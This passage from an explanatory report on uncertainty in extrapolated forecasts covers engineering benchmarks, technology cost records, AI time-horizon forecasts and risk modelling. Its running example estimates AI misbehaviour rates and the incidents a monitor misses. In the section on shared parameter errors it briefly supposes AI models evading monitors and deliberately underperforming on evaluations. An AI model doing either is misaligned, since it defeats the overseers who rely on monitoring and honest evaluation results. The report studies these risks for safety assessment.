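| Boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 96% | 95% | 88% of the few points it answered | 0.36 |

When the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, the intervals from the four conformal methods contained at least 94.6% of the results on every data set, about what their guarantee implies. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval each contained between 40% and 75% of the results on average. The average across these methods was 46% on the five tests that required extrapolation and 81% on the two in which the underlying relationship changed.

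Soft shift reduced coverage less on average, but 10 of the 12 methods had coverage 5 to 10 percentage points lower in their worst subgroup than overall. In the concrete, yacht and ship data, the worst subgroup was the farthest from the training data.

### Frozen trees, wide Gaussian processes and timid ensembles

Intervals from methods based on decision trees don't widen beyond the observed data. A tree sorts inputs by thresholds, so every input beyond the last threshold gets the same prediction and the same interval. In one run on the building data, two tree-based methods predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, but the actual average was 25.4. Tree-based intervals contained only 2% to 4% of the results at 40% glazing, and none on the yacht data. Conformal calibration didn't help, because it adjusted the intervals using errors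 from the range where the trees were accurate.

Gaussian process intervals widen with distance from the observed data, and they achieved the highest coverage largely because they were wide. On the ship data, the intervals from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel contained every hidden value, but they were twice as wide as the target's full range, which made them uninformative to an engineer.

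The choice of kernel had a large effect on coverage. When Lawal and colleagues used the training data to choose it, they got kernels that allow rougher curves on the ship data. Coverage there fell from 100% to 80%, and from 100% to 54% for the version with conformal calibration. On the building data, choosing the kernel the same way raised the conformal version's coverage from 25% to 72%.

The ensemble of neural networks measures uncertainty by how much its five members' predictions differ. The predictions differed more where their errors were larger, but still too little, so the intervals contained only 60% of the results. Multiplying every interval's width by a constant might correct this, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a constant estimated from the training data would work under hard shift.

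Weighted conformal prediction returned an infinite interval for 85% of hard-shift points. On the five extrapolations it did so for 98% of points, which was appropriate. It still gave finite intervals for about 3% of the concrete points, roughly eight per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the truth. On the engine and air-quality data it gave finite intervals more often, and 97% and 95% of them contained the truth. That coverage was not guaranteed, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed.

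Tuning the settings helped only when the test data overlapped with the training data. On test data from the training distribution and under soft shift, settings that improved the intervals on held-out training data also tended to improve them on the test data. Under hard shift, the correlation between the two improvements was 0.04, and tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of cases.

### From concrete and turbines to AI models

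The coverage figures are a poor guide to AI forecasts. They depend on where Lawal and colleagues placed the boundaries and on the physics of each system. Prediction error grew only 1.4-fold for the power station but 70-fold for the yachts, and we can't tell which a more capable AI model would resemble. Even the smallest training set had 154 rows, compared with nine AI models in the running example. The benchmark also left out straight-line regression and random walks, which are much closer to what AI forecasters use.

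The result about tuning carries over better to AI models, because it follows from a lack of data in the range being predicted. Data on slow ships could not show which kernel would work for fast ones, and data on AI models with scores up to 9 can't show which kernel would work at a score of 12.

In the air-quality data, coverage dropped suddenly in December and stayed low until March, at 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process. Tests on the earlier months had given no sign of this. A new training method could cause a similar drop for a forecast of misbehaviour, and it might arrive together with a large jump in capability. The benchmark did not test these two kinds of hard shift together.

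Lawal and colleagues usually kept all the data from one engine in the same set, but they also tried choosing calibration rows at random, so that the same engine appeared in both the training and calibration sets. With random selection, the intervals became 10% to 30% narrower, and coverage for new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points even without any shift. Evaluators could make the same mistake by treating thousands of runs of one AI model as independent data points. They should hold out whole AI models, or whole families if the members share most of their training.

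### Six thousand forecasts of technology costs

Forecasters can sometimes get useful intervals far beyond their data if they have many earlier extrapolations to learn from. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. At each point in each series, they estimated the trend using only the six years of data up to that point, then forecast every later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

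To pool errors from such different technologies, they worked with the logarithm of cost and divided each error by the typical size of that technology's yearly shocks, estimated from the same six years. If costs follow a random walk with drift, the expected square of the normalised error h years ahead is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used, here 5. The second factor is the random-walk formula from earlier, and the first allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks. Nothing in the expression depends on the technology, so a forecast for transistors and one for polyester can test the same formula.

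With m = 5, the formula predicts a typical error of 1.5 yearly shocks after one year, 4.5 after five, 7.7 after ten and 14 after twenty. The actual errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but their squares were about twice as large, which made typical errors about 40% larger. If the errors otherwise followed the predicted distribution, intervals labelled 95% would have contained about 88% of the outcomes. Allowing for correlation between neighbouring shocks removed most of the discrepancy.

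This is a much better record than the engineering methods had under hard shift, even though the longest forecasts reached ahead by four times the span of their data. In the running example, score 15 lies beyond the data by only three-quarters of the observed range. Farmer and Lafond widen their intervals with distance, at a rate they set using actual forecast errors from many technologies.

The test was only partly blind. Farmer and Lafond chose the correlation to match the same errors it was then used to explain, though this was one number fitted to thousands of forecasts. They also selected technologies by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, was one of the 13 they excluded. Many of the forecasts also overlap, so 6,391 greatly overstates the independent evidence. To allow for this, they simulated the entire data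 set and forecasting procedure many times.

When two forecasting methods agree, that may be only weak evidence that either is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods made errors in the same direction and of similar size.

### A year of AI time horizons

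Time horizons allow a rough check of an AI forecast. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and put the doubling time at 212 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days after Sonnet. Extending the trend from Sonnet to that date gives a horizon of 3.0 hours, or 3.2 hours with a starting horizon of 60 minutes and a doubling time of 207 days. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, almost four times the forecast.

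Kwa and colleagues published no interval for this extrapolation. Their 95% interval for the doubling time, 171 to 249 days, implies a horizon of 2.6 to 4.0 hours, so the measured horizon was three times the upper limit. They also reported a doubling time of 104 days for AI models from 2024 alone, which implies a horizon of 9.9 hours, but they considered the 2024 data too limited for a robust extrapolation.

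We can't yet score the published interval for when the horizon will reach one month, which runs from late 2028 to early 2031. Going from 12 hours to a month of work takes 3.8 doublings, so the date can fall in that interval only if the horizon doubles no faster than about every 260 days. That would be slower than the average from 2019 to 2025.

The size of the miss is uncertain, partly because the calculation starts from a single AI model, Sonnet, which was already above the long-run trend. Starting from the trend line would give a lower forecast and a larger miss. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also revised the task suite between the forecast and the outcome, so the two horizons come from different tests.

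On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gives the earlier estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The lower end is still above 4.0 hours. But if METR's experimental correction for noise in the task lengths is right, the horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes and the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5.

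We can avoid the change of suite by using Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The trend from Sonnet gives 2.4 hours for this model, and the first estimate on the original suite was twice as long, at 4 hours 49 minutes. But the 95% interval for that estimate went as low as 1 hour 49 minutes, so measurement error could explain the whole difference.

### Other tests of AI capability forecasts

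Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 AI models. A straight line fitted to the leading models as of the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They chose this date as close to a worst case for the forecast, because reasoning models appeared just afterwards. When they fitted two connected lines to the whole record, the break fell in April 2024, and the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

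How large a miss looks depends on the scale. By Ho and colleagues' conversion between time horizon and capability, a fourfold shortfall in the time horizon is about 0.37 units of capability, or eight months of progress at their average rate of 0.55 units a year.

Forecasters could watch for such breaks and update quickly. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that had none, so a forecaster who revised the trend after every detection would often be responding to noise.

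A METR staff member also soon came to see a more recent forecast of their own as too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes their median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, compared with somewhat less than 20 hours implied by the long-run trend. About a month later, they considered these software forecasts much too conservative. The forecast may be difficult to score because 24 hours is above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

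All these forecasts were too low or seemed likely to be, but their errors are far from independent. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. That acceleration alone could explain all the errors, so they are closer to one failed test than to four.

### Running and scoring a back-test

To back-test an interval method on AI models, a forecaster hides the latest generation, predicts its results from earlier generations and checks whether the intervals contain the actual results. The forecaster has to choose the trend shape, priors and settings without using the hidden generation. If the hidden models affected the capability scores of older ones, the forecaster should recalculate those scores without them.

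Suppose we hide the three most capable AI models in the running example and fit a line to the other six, which have scores from 1 to 6. If the fitted line and scatter stay the same, the 95% prediction interval at score 9 runs from 0.8% to 49%. That interval contains a measured rate near 8.3%, but it would also contain almost any other plausible rate, so the hit is only weak evidence that the method works.

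The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines coverage and width:

score = width + (2/α) × distance from the result to the nearest end of the interval

The second term is a penalty that applies only when the result falls outside the interval. Here α is the share of misses the interval allows, so for a 95% interval the penalty is 40 times the distance between the result and the interval's nearest end. Lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the distribution they actually believe, so deliberately narrowing or widening the interval doesn't improve the expected score.

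At score 12, the regression interval in the running example is 3.3 logits wide and the random-walk interval is 5.6. Both are centred on 23%.

| Measured rate at score 12 | Score of the regression interval | Score of the random-walk interval |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 65% | 10 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 74 | 30 |

The narrower interval scores better if the trend continues and far worse if misbehaviour rises much faster. One result could favour either method by luck, so the forecaster should average the score over many forecasts. The forecaster should also choose a scale before looking at the results, because measuring width in percentage points instead of logits could reverse the ranking.

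The time-horizon check shows how heavily the score penalises a narrow range that misses the result. The range of 2.6 to 4.0 hours is 0.6 doublings wide, and the result was 1.6 doublings above it, which gives a score of 64. A range extending a factor of four either side of 3.0 hours would have just contained the result and scored 4. But choosing a factor of four now relies on hindsight, so this is no evidence that it would work for the next AI model.

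Any back-test is weak because few generations of AI models exist. If eight of ten independent forecast intervals contain the truth, that result is compatible with true coverage anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the method could miss more than half the time or achieve its stated 95% coverage. Even ten hits in ten would only put the lower limit at 69%, and raising it to 90% would take about 35 hits without a miss.

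Reusing the same data to test intervals adds less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The nine AI models in the running example allow ten forecasts if each fit uses at least five models, but those forecasts have only four different models as targets. Testing 20 kinds of misbehaviour in one new generation has a similar problem, because one change in training could push all 20 rates outside their intervals at once.

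Forecasters can at least avoid the influence of hindsight by publishing intervals in advance. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. To score that forecast, evaluators will need tasks many times longer than the 30-hour maximum in METR's suite.

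## How does a wider interval change a risk estimate?

A risk estimate depends on the misbehaviour rate and on other inputs, such as how many chances the AI model gets to misbehave, how often a monitor misses misbehaviour, and how much damage each missed incident causes. Analysts usually combine uncertain inputs by Monte Carlo sampling, in which a program draws one value for each input from its distribution, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times.

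Suppose a developer will give an AI model with a score of 12 a thousand tasks in which it could misbehave. The straight-line forecast for its misbehaviour rate has a median of 23% and a 95% interval of 5.5% to 61%. A monitor misses about 2% of misbehaviour, with a 95% interval that extends a factor of three in either direction. In each round, the program does three things:

1. It draws a logit from the straight-line forecast and converts it to a rate.
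2. It draws a miss rate for the monitor.
3. It multiplies the two rates by 1,000 to get a number of undetected incidents.

The results have a median of about 4.5 incidents and a mean of about 6, and 95% of them lie between roughly 1 and 20. Multiplying the two lower limits together, and then the two upper limits, would give a range of 0.4 to 37, which is too wide because two independent rates are rarely both extreme in the same direction.

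### Parameters from benchmark scores

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method for calculating AI risk. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the expected yearly damage is the product of four parameters: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The parameter values for a world without AI come from incident data, published statistics and expert review.

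No data set links benchmark scores to these parameters, so experts have to estimate the link. The cyber study uses two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities), and ranks their tasks by difficulty. Experts then assume that a given task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate the parameter for attackers with full access to that model. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

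Nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 such judgements for the scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five expert characters, supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

A program fits a distribution to each answer. It then picks one expert at random and draws every parameter from that expert's distributions, so an expert's general pessimism carries through the whole calculation. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the distribution is a PERT curve, a hump between a fixed minimum and maximum, whose mean is

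(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum)/6

If the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the range is 1 to 100, the mean is 23.5. Raising the maximum to 1,000 raises the mean to 173.5, although the most likely number is still 10.

Neither paper has a formula for widening these distributions for AI models beyond the benchmark. The highest level in the cyber study is an AI model that can solve every task, so any stronger model gets the same distribution, as with the tree-based methods in the engineering tests. The methodology paper proposes interpolating and extrapolating the experts' answers into a continuous function, but it doesn't specify how the experts' ranges should change between or beyond those answers.

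The experts' estimates already include some widening within the benchmark. The best AI systems at the time solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so an AI model that solved every task was well beyond any the experts had seen. Their distributions for total risk became more heavy-tailed as capability rose. Claude's estimates showed no such pattern and were least uncertain for current AI systems. The prompts in the methodology paper do mention growing uncertainty, but it grows with the distance between a benchmark task and other kinds of work.

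### Why the mean rises

In the ransomware scenario, the mean of the human experts' distribution for total risk lay above its middle 50%. This happens when a small chance of very large damage dominates the average. A lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the quantity is normal, behaves this way once that logarithm has a standard deviation σ above about 1.35. Its mean is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

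Users might run an AI model 10 million times when the rate of a rare kind of misbehaviour is lognormally distributed, with a median of one in 100 million runs.

| σ | Mean rate as a multiple of the median | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one incident | Chance that the true rate exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rate known) | 1 | 0.10 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 13% | 31% |
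| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74 | 23% | 16% |
| 3 | 90 | 9.0 | 30% | 7% |

At σ = 3, the expected number of incidents is 90 times what it would be if we knew the rate equaled its median, but the chance of at least one incident only triples, to 30%. Half of the expected number comes from a 0.13% chance that the rate is more than 8,000 times the median. An analyst who treated the mean rate as known would wrongly conclude that an incident was almost certain.

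Sampling also becomes unreliable. With 10,000 draws at σ = 3, the standard error of the estimated mean is about 90% of the mean, and most runs give an estimate that is too low.

When a rate is very small, a normal distribution in logits is almost the same as a lognormal distribution for the rate itself, so the widths from earlier sections still apply. Six points beyond the data, the straight line's width of 0.83 logits would make the mean rate 1.4 times the median, and the random walk's width of 1.9 logits would make it six times the median.

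Those figures treat both forecasts as normal, but the regression forecast follows a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. If the logarithm of a quantity with no upper limit, such as damage in dollars, has a t distribution, the quantity's mean is infinite. A simulation will still produce a finite average, but it tends to grow with the number of draws. The analyst has to set a maximum or report percentiles instead of a mean.

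Widening the interval raises the mean much less when the median is already high, because a probability can't exceed 100%. At score 12, replacing the straight line with the random walk raises the mean misbehaviour rate only from about 26% to 29%. When the median is above 50%, widening lowers the mean. For example, the quadratic's forecast for score 15 has a median of 94% but a mean of about 79%.

Narrowing an interval lowers the estimated risk from rare, costly events, as happened in the cyber study. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk was lower with current AI systems than without AI. One reason Claude gave was that unreliable tools could get in an attacker's way. But Murray and colleagues also found that Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the skewed ranges for the world without AI, which reduced the means.

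Parameter errors that share a direction also widen the interval and raise the mean relative to the median. For example, a risk that is the product of four lognormal parameters, each with σ = 0.7, has σ = 1.4 and a mean 2.7 times its median if the errors are independent. If one mistake about the trend shape pushes all four parameters in the same direction by the same amount, the risk has σ = 2.8 and a mean 50 times its median.

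Extrapolation makes shared errors likely, because a jump in capability could both raise the misbehaviour rate and help the AI model evade its monitor. The methodology paper gives another possible cause. If evaluators fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or if it deliberately underperforms, every parameter that depends on its benchmark scores will be too low.

### When more uncertainty lowers the probability of harm

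Many decisions depend on the chance of crossing a threshold rather than on the mean rate. At score 15, the chance that the misbehaviour rate exceeds 80% is about 7% under the straight line and 33% under the mixture of line and quadratic. The mean rate differs much less between the two models, at 50% under the line and 62% under the mixture.

The mixture changes both the centre and the width of the forecast, so we can isolate the effect of width by holding the median at 50% and tripling the scale of the straight-line forecast from 0.83 to 2.5 logits. The chance that the rate exceeds 80% then rises from 7% to 30%, while the chance that it exceeds 20% falls from 93% to about 70%. With a fixed median, extra uncertainty moves the probability of exceeding any threshold towards 50%.

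A wider interval can make a rule more lenient when analysts know less. Murray and colleagues say their method could, for example, give 90% confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Suppose the estimate of that damage is lognormal with a median of $5 billion. Increasing σ from 1 to 2 raises the mean from $8 billion to $37 billion, but lowers the confidence that damage exceeds $1 billion from 95% to 79%. A regulator who intervened only at 90% confidence would act when σ is 1 but not when it is 2.

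Reversing the burden of proof avoids this. If developers had to show with 90% confidence that damage was below a limit, a wider interval would make the test harder to pass whenever the median estimate was below that limit.

Satellite operators have studied the same effect, which they call probability dilution. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, operators estimate the distance between them from imperfect tracking data. The usual calculation puts a normal distribution around the estimated positions and finds the probability that the satellites will collide. The table applies the formula in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) to satellites with an estimated miss distance of five times their combined radius, assuming equal tracking error in both directions.

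| Tracking error (standard deviation, in combined radii) | Calculated probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 3.5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.12% |
| 50 | 0.02% |

As tracking error grows, the calculated probability of a collision first rises, because a collision becomes compatible with the data. It then falls, because the distribution spreads over such a large area that little of it remains in the collision zone. Worse tracking can therefore lower the calculated probability without making the satellites safer.

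A group at NASA Goddard treats a calculated collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Once the tracking error exceeds about 34 times the satellites' combined radius, no encounter can reach that level, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. The calculation would then always give two satellites on a collision course a probability of more than 99.9% of passing safely. Balch and colleagues call this false confidence, meaning that a false statement has a high chance of receiving a high degree of belief. They show that every method that uses an ordinary probability distribution to express uncertainty about a fixed quantity has this problem for some statements.

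Lowering the alarm level only means that the problem starts at a larger tracking error. The Goddard group monitors encounters with probabilities as low as one in 10 million, but the calculated probability can't reach even that level once the tracking error exceeds about 2,200 radii.

Balch and colleagues propose drawing a confidence region at a stated level around each estimated position and moving a satellite whenever the regions overlap. This caps the risk of missing a true collision course at a level the operator chooses, however poor the data. In the simplified case above, a 95% region extends 2.45 times the tracking error. With an error of 50 radii, the operator would have to move the satellite for any estimated miss distance up to about 123 radii, and nearly all of those manoeuvres would be unnecessary.

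### A probability and a bound answer different questions

A Bayesian can reply that the low probability is correct. If the error is 50 radii and the operator knows nothing else, the satellites could be almost anywhere in an area far larger than the collision zone, and about one such encounter in 5,000 would end in a collision. An operator with fuel for only a few manoeuvres needs to know that frequency. The confidence region concerns how often the procedure will fail to warn of a collision when the two satellites really are going to collide. The low probability can be correct even though an alarm set at 0.044% misses every one of these collisions.

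The Bayesian figure is an ordinary frequency only if the prior matches how satellites are actually distributed, and Balch and colleagues accept that it could count as one in that case. Satellite operators can at least check their priors against many past encounters, but forecasters have no collection of AI models with a score of 15 to check theirs against.

The bound is harder to justify for AI than for satellites. The satellite guarantee depends on knowing how tracking errors behave, which past measurements can show, but a guarantee at score 15 would rest on an assumption about the curve. Still, if the median is fixed, extra uncertainty can't lower the upper limit or make a rule based on it more lenient. For example, tripling the scale to 2.5 logits raises the upper limit from 88% to 99.7%.

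In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combined firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. The researchers want the same combination for AI, but point out that developers can't yet give such guarantees for systems whose internal workings are so opaque.

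Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that thresholds should be numerical even when the estimates are uncertain, so that people can tell when they are approaching one. Because of dilution, a threshold needs a number for the level of harm, a number for the level of confidence, and a statement of which side has to reach that confidence.

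### A minimum allowance in earthquake engineering

Engineers who assess earthquake hazards at sites such as nuclear plants use fitted formulas to predict how strongly the ground will shake, given an earthquake's size and distance. They already add uncertainty beyond what these formulas provide. The NGA-West2 project (Bozorgnia, Stewart and colleagues, 2014) updated several of the formulas and a database that covers magnitudes from 3.0 to 7.9.

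The developers of five NGA-West2 formulas for earthquake shaking agreed that each needed extra uncertainty around its median prediction. Al Atik and Youngs (2014) proposed a minimum amount, based on the statistical uncertainty of each formula's predictions. This minimum varies with the earthquake's magnitude, the type of fault movement and the period of the shaking. Statistical uncertainty is generally largest where records are sparse, as for very large earthquakes, for the same reason that leverage in a regression grows away from the centre of the data.

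Unlike the minimum, an adjustment for the 2014 US national hazard maps depends on distance from the earthquake. The code in OpenQuake's *The Hazard Library* sets it separately for bands of magnitude and distance. For earthquakes below magnitude 6 and less than 10 km away, it is 0.37 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 1.45. So even in a field with far more data than AI risk, experts have made the allowance depend on different things.

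To include the allowance in a hazard calculation, Al Atik and Youngs replace the normal distribution with three points, so the calculation needs only three versions of each formula. A common choice weights the median at 63% and the 5th and 95th percentiles at 18.5% each, which reproduces the normal distribution's mean and variance almost exactly.

AI forecasters could copy the idea of a minimum allowance that applies even when all the fitted curves agree, since curves fitted to the same data can share the same error. They would have to set its size by judgement, as with the earlier allowance of 0.2 logits per point for an uncertain capability axis.

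### Testing an AI model closer to the target

Collecting data nearer to score 15 can also narrow the interval. If evaluators test a tenth AI model at score 12 and the residual spread is unchanged, the straight line's half-width at 15 falls from 1.97 to 1.60 logits. Testing a tenth model at score 5 instead would reduce it only to 1.92.

The gain is much larger if the trend might be curved. For the quadratic, the same test at score 12 cuts the interval's half-width at score 15 from 6.8 to about 2.7 logits, because it limits how strongly the curve can bend. The test also helps to choose between the line and the quadratic. A result exactly on the line would raise the line's weight from 0.58 to about 0.72, and a result exactly on the quadratic would lower it to about 0.16.

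A surprising result can make the interval wider. If the tenth AI model misbehaved in 65% of runs instead of the predicted 23%, the residual standard deviation would rise from 0.5 to 0.66. The straight-line forecast at 15 would then be 77%, with an interval of 29% to 96% and a half-width of 2.1 logits. The new forecast would still be better, because the old interval was centred too low and its width was calculated from too small a spread.

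Evaluators can get such a measurement before anyone builds the AI model at 15 if the developer increases capability in steps and lets them test each one. Whether this is the best use of their time depends on the other parameters. In the monitoring example, learning that the misbehaviour rate was exactly 23% would narrow the range of undetected incidents from roughly 1–20 to 1.5–14. The remaining uncertainty comes from the monitor. In the cyber study, all four parameters contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total risk, so no single measurement would have removed most of it.

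### What to report with the interval

Readers can judge an extrapolated interval only if they know which assumptions produced its width. The table gives an example for score 15, using the straight line whose slope varies beyond score 9.

| What to state | Entry in the running example |
|---|---|
| Axis | Capability score |
| Distance | 6 points beyond the highest tested score, or 75% of the observed range |
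| Trend shapes and weights | Straight line only; beyond score 9 its slope typically changes by 0.1 over one point |
| Forecast | Median 50%, 95% interval 5.7–94% |
| Share of the variance from the prior | 51% |
| Interval with half or twice the assumed change in slope | 10–90% or 1.1–99% |

We set the wandering to zero and recalculate to find how much of the variance comes from the prior. The variance falls from 1.41 to 0.69, so the prior contributes 51% of it. The half-width falls by a smaller proportion, from 2.8 to 2.0 logits, because it scales with the square root of the variance.

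When a forecast averages over several curve shapes, the report should show how the estimate changes under other prior weights. The 33% chance that the rate exceeds 80% came from equal prior weights for the line and the quadratic. A prior weight of 10% on the quadratic would give a 12% chance, and a weight of 90% would give 60%. The report should also say whether anyone has tested the method beyond its data, since 95% intervals have often contained far fewer than 95% of the results there.
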